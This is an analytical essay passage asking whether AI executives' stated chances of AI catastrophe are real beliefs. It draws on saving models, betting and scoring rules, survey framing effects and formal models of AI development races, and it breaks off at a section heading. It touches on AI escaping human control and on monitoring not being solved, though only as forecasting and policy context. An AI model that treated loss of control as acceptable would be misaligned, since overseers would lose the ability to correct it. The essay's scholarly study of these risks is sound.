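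Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, examine what analysts tell people in private. Earlier research had found that analysts often issue overly optimistic recommendations to generate trades from the public, yet also give useful information to a small circle of fund managers. A similar study of AI executives would compare what they tell investors with what they tell legislators.

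### No hedge against extinction

Critics suspected the mortgage bankers of hiding a danger they knew about, but suspect AI executives of announcing one they don't believe in. Researchers could in principle use the same kind of test here, by comparing the private choices of people who report a high chance of catastrophe with those of similar people who don't.

A banker who expected house prices to fall could sell his house and keep the cash. Nobody can protect himself against extinction this way, because no asset would be of use to its owner afterwards. For the same reason, an executive's fear of extinction doesn't affect his choice between shares in his AI company and government bonds. If Malmendier and Tate's method showed that an AI founder was holding too much of his own company's stock, we could conclude that he expected the company to do very well if humanity survives, but not that his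 stated 25 percent chance of extinction was insincere.

If people survived the catastrophe, the executive would have to guess which property claims would still be honored, and an observer would have to know that guess before inferring anything from his portfolio.

### Saving and interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that financial prices can help forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that either greatly speeds up economic growth or threatens human existence. People who fear extinction have less reason to save, because they may not live to spend the money. People who expect an economic boom also have less reason to save, because they will be richer later and an extra dollar will matter less to them. If many people expect either outcome, borrowers must offer more to attract savings, so real interest rates (rates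 after inflation) should rise.

The usual condition for a saver who is content with his plans is

u′(now) = β × (1 − p) × (1 + r) × u′(later).

Here u′ is the value of an extra dollar of spending, β is the weight he gives to next year because of ordinary impatience, p is the chance of extinction within the year, and r is the real interest rate. If p rises, or if he expects to be rich and u′(later) falls, r must rise to keep the two sides equal.

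Expectations of explosive growth can raise interest rates far more than fears of extinction of the size that AI executives report. A 25 percent chance of extinction, spread evenly over ten years, is about 2.8 percent a year and would raise the required interest rate by roughly 3 percentage points. A 10 percent chance over the decade would raise it by about 1 point. If people instead expected their spending to grow by 30 percent a year rather than 2 percent, the required rate would rise by about 28 points, assuming that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much.

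In the post that first set out the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) uses the same reasoning and notes that it applies even to assets with no direct connection to AI, such as US Treasury bonds.

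One objection is that hardly anyone behaves this way. A person who thinks extinction has a 25 percent chance must still plan for the 75 percent chance that it doesn't happen, in which case they will have to repay their debts and will be poor if they have spent too much. The formula already allows for this, since it implies only that people should save a little less, not that they should act as if extinction were certain. But it assumes that people adjust their saving to remote and unfamiliar risks, which many may never do.

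Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) accepts that the reasoning is simple but raises a second objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". An extra dollar would matter less in the future if AI only made today's goods more plentiful. But it might matter more if AI made possible things that nobody can buy now, such as decades of additional healthy life, and people who expected that would have a reason to save.

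People may also want wealth because it improves their position relative to others. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI replaces human labor, and each household's share of the AI labor depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. In the baseline scenarios, this competition raises one-year interest rates to 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without it. Rates still rise, as Chow and colleagues predict, but households that expect transformative AI have a strong motive to accumulate wealth. An AI executive who saves heavily could be doing so because he believes his own forecasts.

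Even if the argument is right, a market rate reflects the expectations of millions of investors, and a few executives can't move it much. Low rates could show that most investors disagree with the executives, but not that the executives doubt their own public statements. An executive who thought the market was wrong could borrow for decades at a fixed rate or bet against long-term bonds. Either bet would pay off if other investors came to expect a catastrophe while there was still time to spend the winnings, which makes it about the closest thing available to a hedge. But it would pay off just as well if they came to expect a boom, so it wouldn't reveal which outcome the executive expected.

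### Private choices that could still be informative

How quickly someone spends their wealth is more promising evidence of their beliefs than how they invest it. In a simple version of the saving model, a person who would otherwise spend 2 percent of their wealth each year would spend nearly 5 percent if they faced the yearly extinction risk calculated above indefinitely. But a billionaire may not want to spend even 2 percent on himself, and he may be keeping the rest for philanthropy or to control his company. He would also spend more if he expected a boom, so a burst of spending would not be good evidence of fear.

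Executives' sales of company shares can show what they expect the company to be worth, but they may also sell to spread their risks or pay tax, and may keep shares to retain control or reassure investors. Malmendier and Tate's sample excluded newly listed companies, where insiders face tighter limits on selling, so their method would be poorly suited to an AI company that has just gone public.

Decisions about family and work depend less on the value of money. Someone who expected a substantial chance of catastrophe within ten years might put off long training for a career, or bring forward things they had planned for retirement. They might hesitate to have children, or they might equally want children soon and think a 75 percent chance of a good future is enough. A remote refuge would be ambiguous evidence too, because it could also be meant for a pandemic.

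A study like Cheng and colleagues' would be more likely to succeed with AI companies' senior staff than with their few chief executives. Researchers could compare the staff's pension contributions, borrowing and family plans with those of engineers of similar age and wealth at other technology firms, and could ask both groups beforehand what they expected from AI. The comparison would remove some effects of high pay and a technical career, but not the effect of choosing to work in AI, which attracts people with unusual hopes as well as unusual fears. A difference between the groups would show at most that one was more worried, not how likely either group thought a catastrophe was.

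## Whether a spoken percentage is a degree of belief

Asking executives how likely they think a catastrophe is would settle little if their answers were not really estimates. The best-known answers came up in conversation. At a conference in July 2023, the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI. Amodei guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", as Oreskovic (2023) reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. In September 2025 an interviewer asked for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he replied "I really hate that term", then gave a figure of 25 percent, with a 75 percent chance that things go "really, really well".

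The popular argument compares these numbers with Amodei's conduct, so it works only if they are his degrees of belief. He could instead be using them to express worry, or to give the sort of answer people expect on a stage.

### The event, the date and the conditions

Amodei didn't say on either occasion what event he meant, by when, or on what assumptions. Earlier in the 2023 conversation, he had sorted AI's dangers into short-term ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term ones such as the misuse of models in biology, and the long-term one of models becoming too autonomous to control, with existential risk at the extreme end. He didn't say which of these would count as going wrong.

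Journalists have differed on which outcome the percentage refers to. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the 2025 figure as the chance of a "society-ending disaster", while the headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* mentioned job losses and security risks. Axios had earlier presented Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent as the chance that AI "wipes away our species". A website's summary of a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), applies the same range to "civilizational collapse". If only 5 of the 25 percentage points were for extinction and the other 20 were for severe but recoverable harms, the gamble would be quite different, though still riskier than any bridge engineer would accept.

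The probability of a catastrophe depends on the date as much as the event, so someone who says "25 percent" without a date could be either worried about AI or skeptical of the risk. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described a study of 22 people divided into these two groups. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.1 percent. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included other disasters, such as AI causing the population to fall by half, the worried group answered 40 percent and the skeptics 30 percent.

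Sundar Pichai was optimistic despite a high underlying risk because he thought that the higher the risk became, the more likely humanity would be to rally against it. He evidently had two probabilities in mind, a high one assuming nobody responds and a lower one assuming people do, but he did not give a number for either. Amodei's 25 percent could rest on either assumption. The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture* quotes an exchange from a 2026 documentary that compares the risk to an airplane with a 25 percent chance of crashing. The reply is that "25% is too high" and that the goal is to make it much lower. That suggests further work could reduce the risk, but it is unclear how much of the expected work the figure already includes. The figure may also depend on which companies build the technology.

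Evan Hubinger was more specific when he backed Coxon in September 2026. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He said his worry was future superintelligence rather than present models.

Researchers who survey experts try to settle such details in advance. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study conducted in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for the period from 2025 to 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if organizations and governments carried on as usual. For the most dangerous capabilities of AI systems, Axios reported a figure of 12 percent with efforts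 to reduce the risk and over 20 percent without them. These numbers resemble Amodei's, but they offer little support for a 25 percent chance of extinction, because the definition of catastrophe includes far smaller events. A single severe hurricane can do $100 billion in damage. The definition is also partly vague, since MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists intangible harms on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

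The same group of experts can give very different probabilities depending on the details of the question. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gave this a 0.08 percent chance by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures were 1 and 10 percent. For a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median was 62 percent. Someone asked whether AI will go badly wrong could answer with any of these figures.

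### Bets and scores

Even when a question is complete, the percentage a person gives in answer may not be their degree of belief. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that the strength of a belief is how far a person is prepared to act on it, and that bets can measure that strength. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

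These prices have to fit together. Amodei's 25 and 75 percent add up to 100, which leaves no probability for a mixed future. Suppose he kept both figures but also gave a mixed future a 10 percent chance. He would pay 25, 75 and 10 cents for tickets on the three outcomes, $1.10 in all, and only one ticket could pay its dollar. He would lose 10 cents whatever happened. Prices that obey the laws of probability, which philosophers call coherent, protect a person from such sure losses. Someone who held the two figures as credences would revise at least one of them after noticing that a mixed future was possible. That person should also give much the same answer next month if they have learned nothing new.

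Forecasters check one another with scoring rules. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster whose credence is 0.25, and who reports it honestly, expects a score of

0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875.

If he reports 0.10 to sound calm, his expected penalty is 0.25 × 0.90² + 0.75 × 0.10² = 0.21. It is also 0.21 if he reports 0.40 to sound concerned. His expected penalty is lowest when he reports what he believes, and a scoring rule with this property is called proper.

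Both methods fail for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect on the ticket or compute the score. A forecast can be scored only if humanity survives, and its Brier score is then the square of the forecast. Since lower scores are better, a forecaster who cared about his record would say zero, whatever he believed.

A skeptic could get around the problem of collecting on a bet about extinction by paying first. He gives the executive $100 today, and the executive repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity is still here. If the executive saw no danger and would accept a loan at 5 percent a year, he would agree to repay up to $163. If he thinks there is a 25 percent chance of extinction in that time, he should agree to repay up to $217, because he sees only a 75 percent chance of having to repay. The difference is about 3 points of yearly interest, the same as in the saving model.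 An observer would need to know the executive's ordinary attitude to borrowing very precisely to detect it, and a billionaire might not care about either sum.

### Why a false number need not be a lie

Ramsey's definition supports the popular argument's claim about what an executive believes, but weakens its claim that he is lying. If a credence is whatever guides action, then a critic who shows that an executive acts as though the danger were 1 percent has shown that his credence is 1 percent, and that the 25 percent he stated was not his credence. But this doesn't show that he lied. Lying means saying what you believe to be false, and the executive may have asked himself how likely catastrophe felt, come up with 25 percent, and been wrong about his own state of mind. People make similar mistakes about how bravely they would behave in a fire.

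The critic could instead define a credence as something a person can find by introspection and report. An executive could then lie by finding one number and announcing another. But under this definition people need not act on the number they find, so his conduct no longer proves that the announcement was false. The popular argument seems stronger than it is because it relies on the first definition to infer disbelief from conduct, then on the second to infer dishonesty from disbelief.

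The claim that someone acts as though the danger were 1 percent is also a claim about his values. Ramsey dealt with this by starting with propositions whose truth the person doesn't care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Bets on these show how much the person values various outcomes, which an observer must know before measuring his other beliefs. Human extinction is very different from a coin toss in this respect, because there is hardly anything people care about more.

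A less strict view is that readiness to act is one of several signs of belief, along with what a person sincerely asserts, what surprises them and what worries them. On this view, an executive who says 25 percent and keeps building has given mixed signs, and there may be no single number that fits all of those signs.

### How the question changes the answer

People often use percentages for something other than a probability. Surveys attract many answers of 50 percent, and the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that some respondents use "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that this "fifty-fifty blip" was less of a problem when probabilities were communicated in numbers, or in words and numbers together, than in words alone. Participants also told low probabilities from high ones better when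 they saw numbers. These results favor percentages, but 25 percent might still be a vague answer like 50, a round figure for something that probably won't happen but shouldn't be dismissed.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. The researchers then surveyed the same people again, but showed them the known probabilities of some rare events and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million.

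The second set of answers can't be taken as what people really believed. The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. When they later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still listed. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or on superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, who might be harder to sway.

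Comparison figures can improve an estimate as well as mislead. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was lower than one in a million. After Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000. He presented this as a single case, and stings have a known death rate to check estimates against.

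Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave an estimate on a New York Times podcast. Karger recalled that she said she had to be an optimist and so would lean toward a lower risk, then gave a figure of about 15 percent. Amodei also predicted that things would go really well before he gave his 10 or 20 percent in 2023, yet critics quote his figures as a confession. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, and that numbers do the opposite. A listener who hears "25 percent" learns roughly how likely the speaker thinks something is, but has to guess whether the speaker means that everyone should stop, hurry or buy insurance.

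### Vague belief, worry or social convention

On the most charitable interpretation, Amodei has a real credence that is too vague for one number. Philosophers and statisticians represent such beliefs with imprecise probabilities, which are ranges or sets of probabilities. Someone with a range of 10 to 25 percent would buy de Finetti's ticket for less than 10 cents, sell it for more than 25 cents, and might do neither at prices in between.

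A vague credence makes conduct even harder to interpret. Suppose an executive puts the probability of catastrophe between 10 and 25 percent, and values success at 1, catastrophe at −5 and abstaining at 0. At 10 percent, building has an expected utility of 0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 5 = 0.40, so he should build. At 25 percent it is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.50, so he shouldn't. Theorists disagree about what he should do given the whole range. Some would let him choose any option that at least one probability in the range supports, which permits building. Others would have him judge each option by its worst expected utility across the range, which forbids it. He could therefore believe everything he says, build anyway, and be open to criticism only for his attitude to uncertainty. But this defense depends on the range, whose ends are no easier to justify than a single figure. It's hard to say, for example,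 why the lower end should be 10 percent rather than 4.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has put the chance at 10 to 20 percent, largely agrees about his own figure. He told CNN that anyone who gives probabilities like that is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. Hinton could still be sincerely afraid, but his admission means that the difference between 15 and 25 percent is not very informative.

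Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way for people in the AI safety community to show commitment to the cause. An executive would have a reason to avoid tiny numbers when recruiting from that community and huge ones when trying to win customers. Amodei's dislike of the term suggests that he answers because interviewers keep asking. But he could still believe the figure he gives, even if it suits the occasion.

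These interpretations would lead to different answers under closer questioning. Someone with a vague credence should give a lower figure for extinction by 2030 than for a catastrophe of any kind by 2100. Someone who was only expressing worry might give about 20 percent for both, and someone following a social convention would give different audiences different answers.

### Whether such numbers are worth having

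Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability needs a basis that others can inspect. Insurers can use records of past accidents, and astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one. There are no comparable events and no reliable model for extinction from AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

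They also argue that a good record on other questions cannot show that a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe is reliable. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never reports less than 1 percent. Showing with the Brier score that he was worse than an honest rival would take on the order of a trillion forecasts. This is a strong reason not to trust anyone's estimate of very rare events, but it has less force against a figure as high as 25 percent. If twenty comparable occasions passed without a catastrophe, that figure would already look wrong, because at 25 percent such a run would have a probability of only about 0.3 percent. The obstacle to testing figures like Amodei's is that there are no comparable occasions.

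Molly Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that everyone who discusses the future makes forecasts, including critics who call a risk negligible. She added that words like "negligible" mean different things to different people. Numbers also let observers see when forecasters change their minds. In December 2021, while commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, the Metaculus community put the chance at 34 percent. That estimate rose to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24.

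Another of her examples supports her case by accident. She imagines a skeptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The skeptic gives such an attack a 1 percent chance. Since 1 percent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, the skeptic's current estimate should be at least that high, which is ten times the stated figure. A reader can find this mistake only because she used numbers, and nobody would have noticed it if her skeptic had moved from "negligible" to "small".

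Hickman also wants to judge forecasters by their shorter-term predictions about AI, but so far this has done little to show whose forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them overall, even though their median estimates of extinction from AI had differed by a factor of eight.

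Narayanan and Kapoor criticize governments that would restrict AI based on such estimates, but allow that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. They question whether the estimates deserve anyone's trust. A person can hold a belief without good reason and still act on it, so an executive's estimate of 25 percent could be useless to a legislator and still be exactly what he believes.

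An interviewer could learn much more by asking a few further questions, starting with how much of the 25 percent is for extinction, how much for a permanent loss of control, and how much for harms that people could recover from. The interviewer could then ask for the chance of each by 2030 and by 2100, and whether the figures assume that present safety work succeeds. It would help to ask for some answers as "1 in X", alongside risks with known odds, and to repeat the questions months later without reminding the executive of his earlier answers. The interviewer could also ask what evidence would halve or double the 25 percent, and what the executive's company would do differently if he thought the chance was 2 percent. If he couldn't name anything it would do differently, the number would probably have little to do with how he runs the company.

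## The overall risk and the risk that depends on one firm's decision

An executive who says 25 percent is normally giving the overall risk, which is the probability of catastrophe averaged over everything that anyone might do. His decision depends on action-conditional risks. An action-conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that a particular actor takes a particular action, and the overall risk is a weighted average of these:

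overall risk = Σ P(a) × P(catastrophe | a),

where a stands for each course of action in turn and P(a) is how likely he thinks it is.

Suppose an executive puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent if his firm builds, 27 percent if it alone abstains, and 3 percent if everyone stops. He thinks there is a 95 percent chance that his firm will build, a 4 percent chance that it alone will abstain, and a 1 percent chance that everyone will stop. His overall estimate of the risk is 0.95 × 25 + 0.04 × 27 + 0.01 × 3, or 24.9 percent, which he rounds to 25 when he tells an interviewer. The overall estimate is close to 25 because he is almost certain that his firm will build.

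He keeps building because it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 27% to 25%. He would do so even if he thought catastrophe was ten times as bad as success is good, because abstaining no longer removes the danger and makes the same catastrophe more likely.

He should also press hard for a joint stop, which would lower the risk by 22 points. If success counts as a gain of 1, catastrophe as a loss of k, and a future without advanced AI as 0, then building has an expected utility of 0.75 − 0.25k and a joint stop has one of −0.03k. He should therefore prefer the joint stop if k is more than about 3.4. Raising the chance of a joint stop by ten percentage points would cut the risk by 2.2 points, slightly more than his company's existence cuts it.

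If the risk without his company's AI were 23 percent instead of 27, his overall risk would be 24.7 percent and he would still tell the interviewer 25, but building would now add 2 points of danger. He might build anyway if he cared enough about who succeeds. If catastrophe is ten times as bad as success is good, a good future without his company's AI would have to be worth about 29 percent less to him than one with it. He states 25 percent in both cases, so that figure can't show whether his conduct fits his beliefs. An observer also needs to know how much building changes the risk, which executives rarely say.

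### Amodei's claim about the second number

Amodei has not given a figure for the risk in a world without Anthropic, but his claim that a careful company lowers the total risk implies that it would be higher. He argued against the picture of "grim cosmic dice" in his November 2026 essay, saying that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

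A careful company can make its own models safer, but this does little to make other companies' models safer. Amodei's answer is what he calls a "Race to the Top". He means that rivals adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, that its published risk analyses improve public oversight, and that competition for staff spreads good practice. He denies that the phrase means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a recruit says that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

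Amodei says a company has more power to pull others upward when it leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His promise to stop if safe AI came to seem impossible follows from this argument, because Anthropic's example would then be worthless and the company would only affect the speed of the race.

Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, so he doesn't seek the 3 percent outcome in the example, but he does want a slower race. In his September essay, he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but he said that common limits on the rate of progress required the rest of the industry to take part, and that some also required government support.

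Leaders at OpenAI have made similar appeals. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, warned that a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". Someone who believed the three numbers would likely make such appeals. But a New York legislator, Alex Bores, pointed out in the same article that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Someone who thought shared restraint would cut the risk from 25 percent to 3 percent would need a good reason to oppose rules that also bind his rivals.

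One explanation for their weak efforts is that they think a joint stop can't be achieved. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Axios reported that Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very hard to restrain it at all. In his testimony at openparliament.ca, David Krueger said the executives are wrong to believe that nothing can defuse the race. He argued that it could not continue at anything like its present pace without enormous stocks of chips and the energy to run data centers. He also mentioned motives other than fear of rivals, such as the desire for money and, in some people, a wish to see AI replace humanity.

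### How much influence the defenses require

Executives who say that AI would be built anyway are claiming to have little influence, unlike those who say they raise the industry's standards. If AI is happening whether or not he takes part, as Musk has remarked, the first two numbers are both 25, and the risk is the same whether or not he builds. The danger then has no bearing on his decision, and he can make it for money, curiosity or pride. This defense would excuse building at a stated risk of 90 percent as easily as at 1 percent, so if he sincerely believes it, his decision to build is not evidence of how likely he thinks catastrophe is.

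Amodei's defense works only if the first number is lower than the second. Anthropic made the same claim about pausing in its February 2026 policy document. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", according to the passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

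A company could have enough influence to improve its rivals' safety but not enough to slow them down, if rivals copy measures that are easy to adopt and ignore those that would hurt their business. A published safety technique saves a rival work, and a reputation for responsibility helps it hire, but a slowdown could lose it customers. The presence of several companies can also guarantee that somebody builds advanced AI, even though each company affects how the others build it.

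A company that can't prevent advanced AI may still bring it closer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe without the company is 27 percent, rivals copying its safety practices lowers the risk by 5 points, and the competition it creates adds 3. The resulting risk is 25 percent, so the company does good on balance. If the risk without the company is 23 percent and the competition adds 7 points, the same 5-point reduction again leaves a risk of 25 percent, but the company does harm. Evidence that rivals have copied its safety practices supports the 5-point reduction in both cases, but doesn't show whether the competition adds 3 points or 7.

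Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing toward superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, Anthropic induces others to run both races. He also thinks Anthropic's standard of safety is still badly inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote but thinks the example is weaker from there. If a company following just behind kept 4 of the 5 points of benefit and added only 1 point of risk through competition, the overall risk would be 24 percent, lower than if it led or quit. Amodei could therefore be right that it is better for Anthropic to exist and still be wrong to keep it at the front.

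### Models of the race

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of such races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the best-known one, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, wins, and its AI is safe with probability s and disastrous otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

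Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. A team has no reason to change its safety further when the two effects balance, at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety of one-half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, the danger disappears. More information makes matters worse here: if the two original teams know their own capabilities, or both know everyone's, the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

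The model shows how people who all fear disaster can cause it. If two teams both took full precautions, each would have an expected utility of one-half, twice what it gets in the race, but either could gain by cutting corners while the other did not. The model gives less support to the claim that abstaining is dangerous. If one of the five teams withdraws, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 75 percent. Fewer teams are safer unless each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, extra teams can reduce the danger because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that has taken risks. But the teams differ only in capability, so the model leaves out the possibility Amodei relies on, that one team is more conscientious than the rest.

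Much the same is true of a model with numbers very close to those in the example. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three identical companies that choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going faster improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize but gives safety research less time to catch up, and a catastrophe at any of the companies wipes out all three. Each company ignores the harm its extra speed does to the other two.

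Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company will accept it. For N companies with a monthly discount rate r, the threshold is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan's figures are N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which give 8.3 percent a month. A common rule that moved all three together would require only 0.25 percent, because none of them could use a delay to overtake the others. Most of the difference comes from the prize.

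If all three companies race, the risk is 75 percent, and a common rule lowers it to 6 percent. In a version that starts from 25 percent, the rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario and set κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, so these results illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. With two companies in the race instead of three, the risk is 53 percent. Restraint by one company achieves far less than a common rule, but it does lower the risk, so the second number in the example is below 25.

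Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, allows one developer to think itself safer than its rival. Tan compares the payoff from deploying first with the payoff from letting the rival do so. If both are equally careful, the expected cost of catastrophe appears in both payoffs and cancels, so even an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. If a developer believes that its AI would be safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with probability π₂, and D is the cost of catastrophe, going first has an additional value of

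D × (π₁ − π₂),

which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the example this is 2 percent of D. The worse the executive thinks catastrophe would be, the more eager he should be to get there first.

On this account, a decision to build could be a sign of fear. But every developer can claim the premium. Tan observes that Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified their participation by suggesting that the alternatives are worse, and they can't all be the most careful. D also cancels only if the rival will deploy immediately when the developer waits. If the rival would wait too, delay reduces the danger and D matters again.

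In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can see and respond to each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and there is danger only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can advance their AI no faster than safety knowledge even though they care only about profit. A firm that pulls ahead gains little, because its rival races to catch up and the danger threatens the leader's profits too.

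At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Executives who are sure that nobody else will slow down may then help bring about the race they fear. This is a more precise version of Krueger's complaint. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable systems, because one can build a lead before the other notices. Fudenberg and Koh leave out rivals who don't believe in the danger.

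### Rivals who reason alike

An executive who arrives at 27 percent usually treats his rivals' decisions as fixed. Yet those rivals read the same research, hire from the same pool and see the same accidents. If each of three executives builds because the other two will, each is taking as given decisions that the others reached by the same reasoning as his. Their choices may therefore be correlated, in which case whatever persuades one to stop would probably persuade the others.

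An executive who reasons causally considers what his choice would bring about, so he can't take credit for rivals who would have stopped anyway for the same reasons. If he reasons evidentially, he considers what he should expect given that he makes the choice, so if he finds himself stopping, he should think it more likely that they are stopping too. Both kinds of reasoning allow for rivals who stop because they saw him stop.

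The correlation doesn't have to be strong to reverse the decision. If q is the probability that everyone stops given that he does, the risk of abstaining is 3q + 27(1 − q), or 27 − 24q percent. This is below 25 percent when q is more than one in twelve. On risk alone, someone who reasons evidentially should then abstain. Someone who reasons causally should abstain only if his stopping has more than a one-in-twelve chance of making everyone else stop.

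Some evidence suggests that the companies move together. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day in September 2026, but as Gan notes, the accord provides for safety audits and sets no limit on speed. Supporting restraint is also much easier than being the first to exercise it. And the risk falls to 3 percent only if everyone stops, including developers in China and companies whose leaders don't share the fear, and similar reasoning among frightened executives is poor evidence of how people without that fear will act.

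### Evidence about one company's effect

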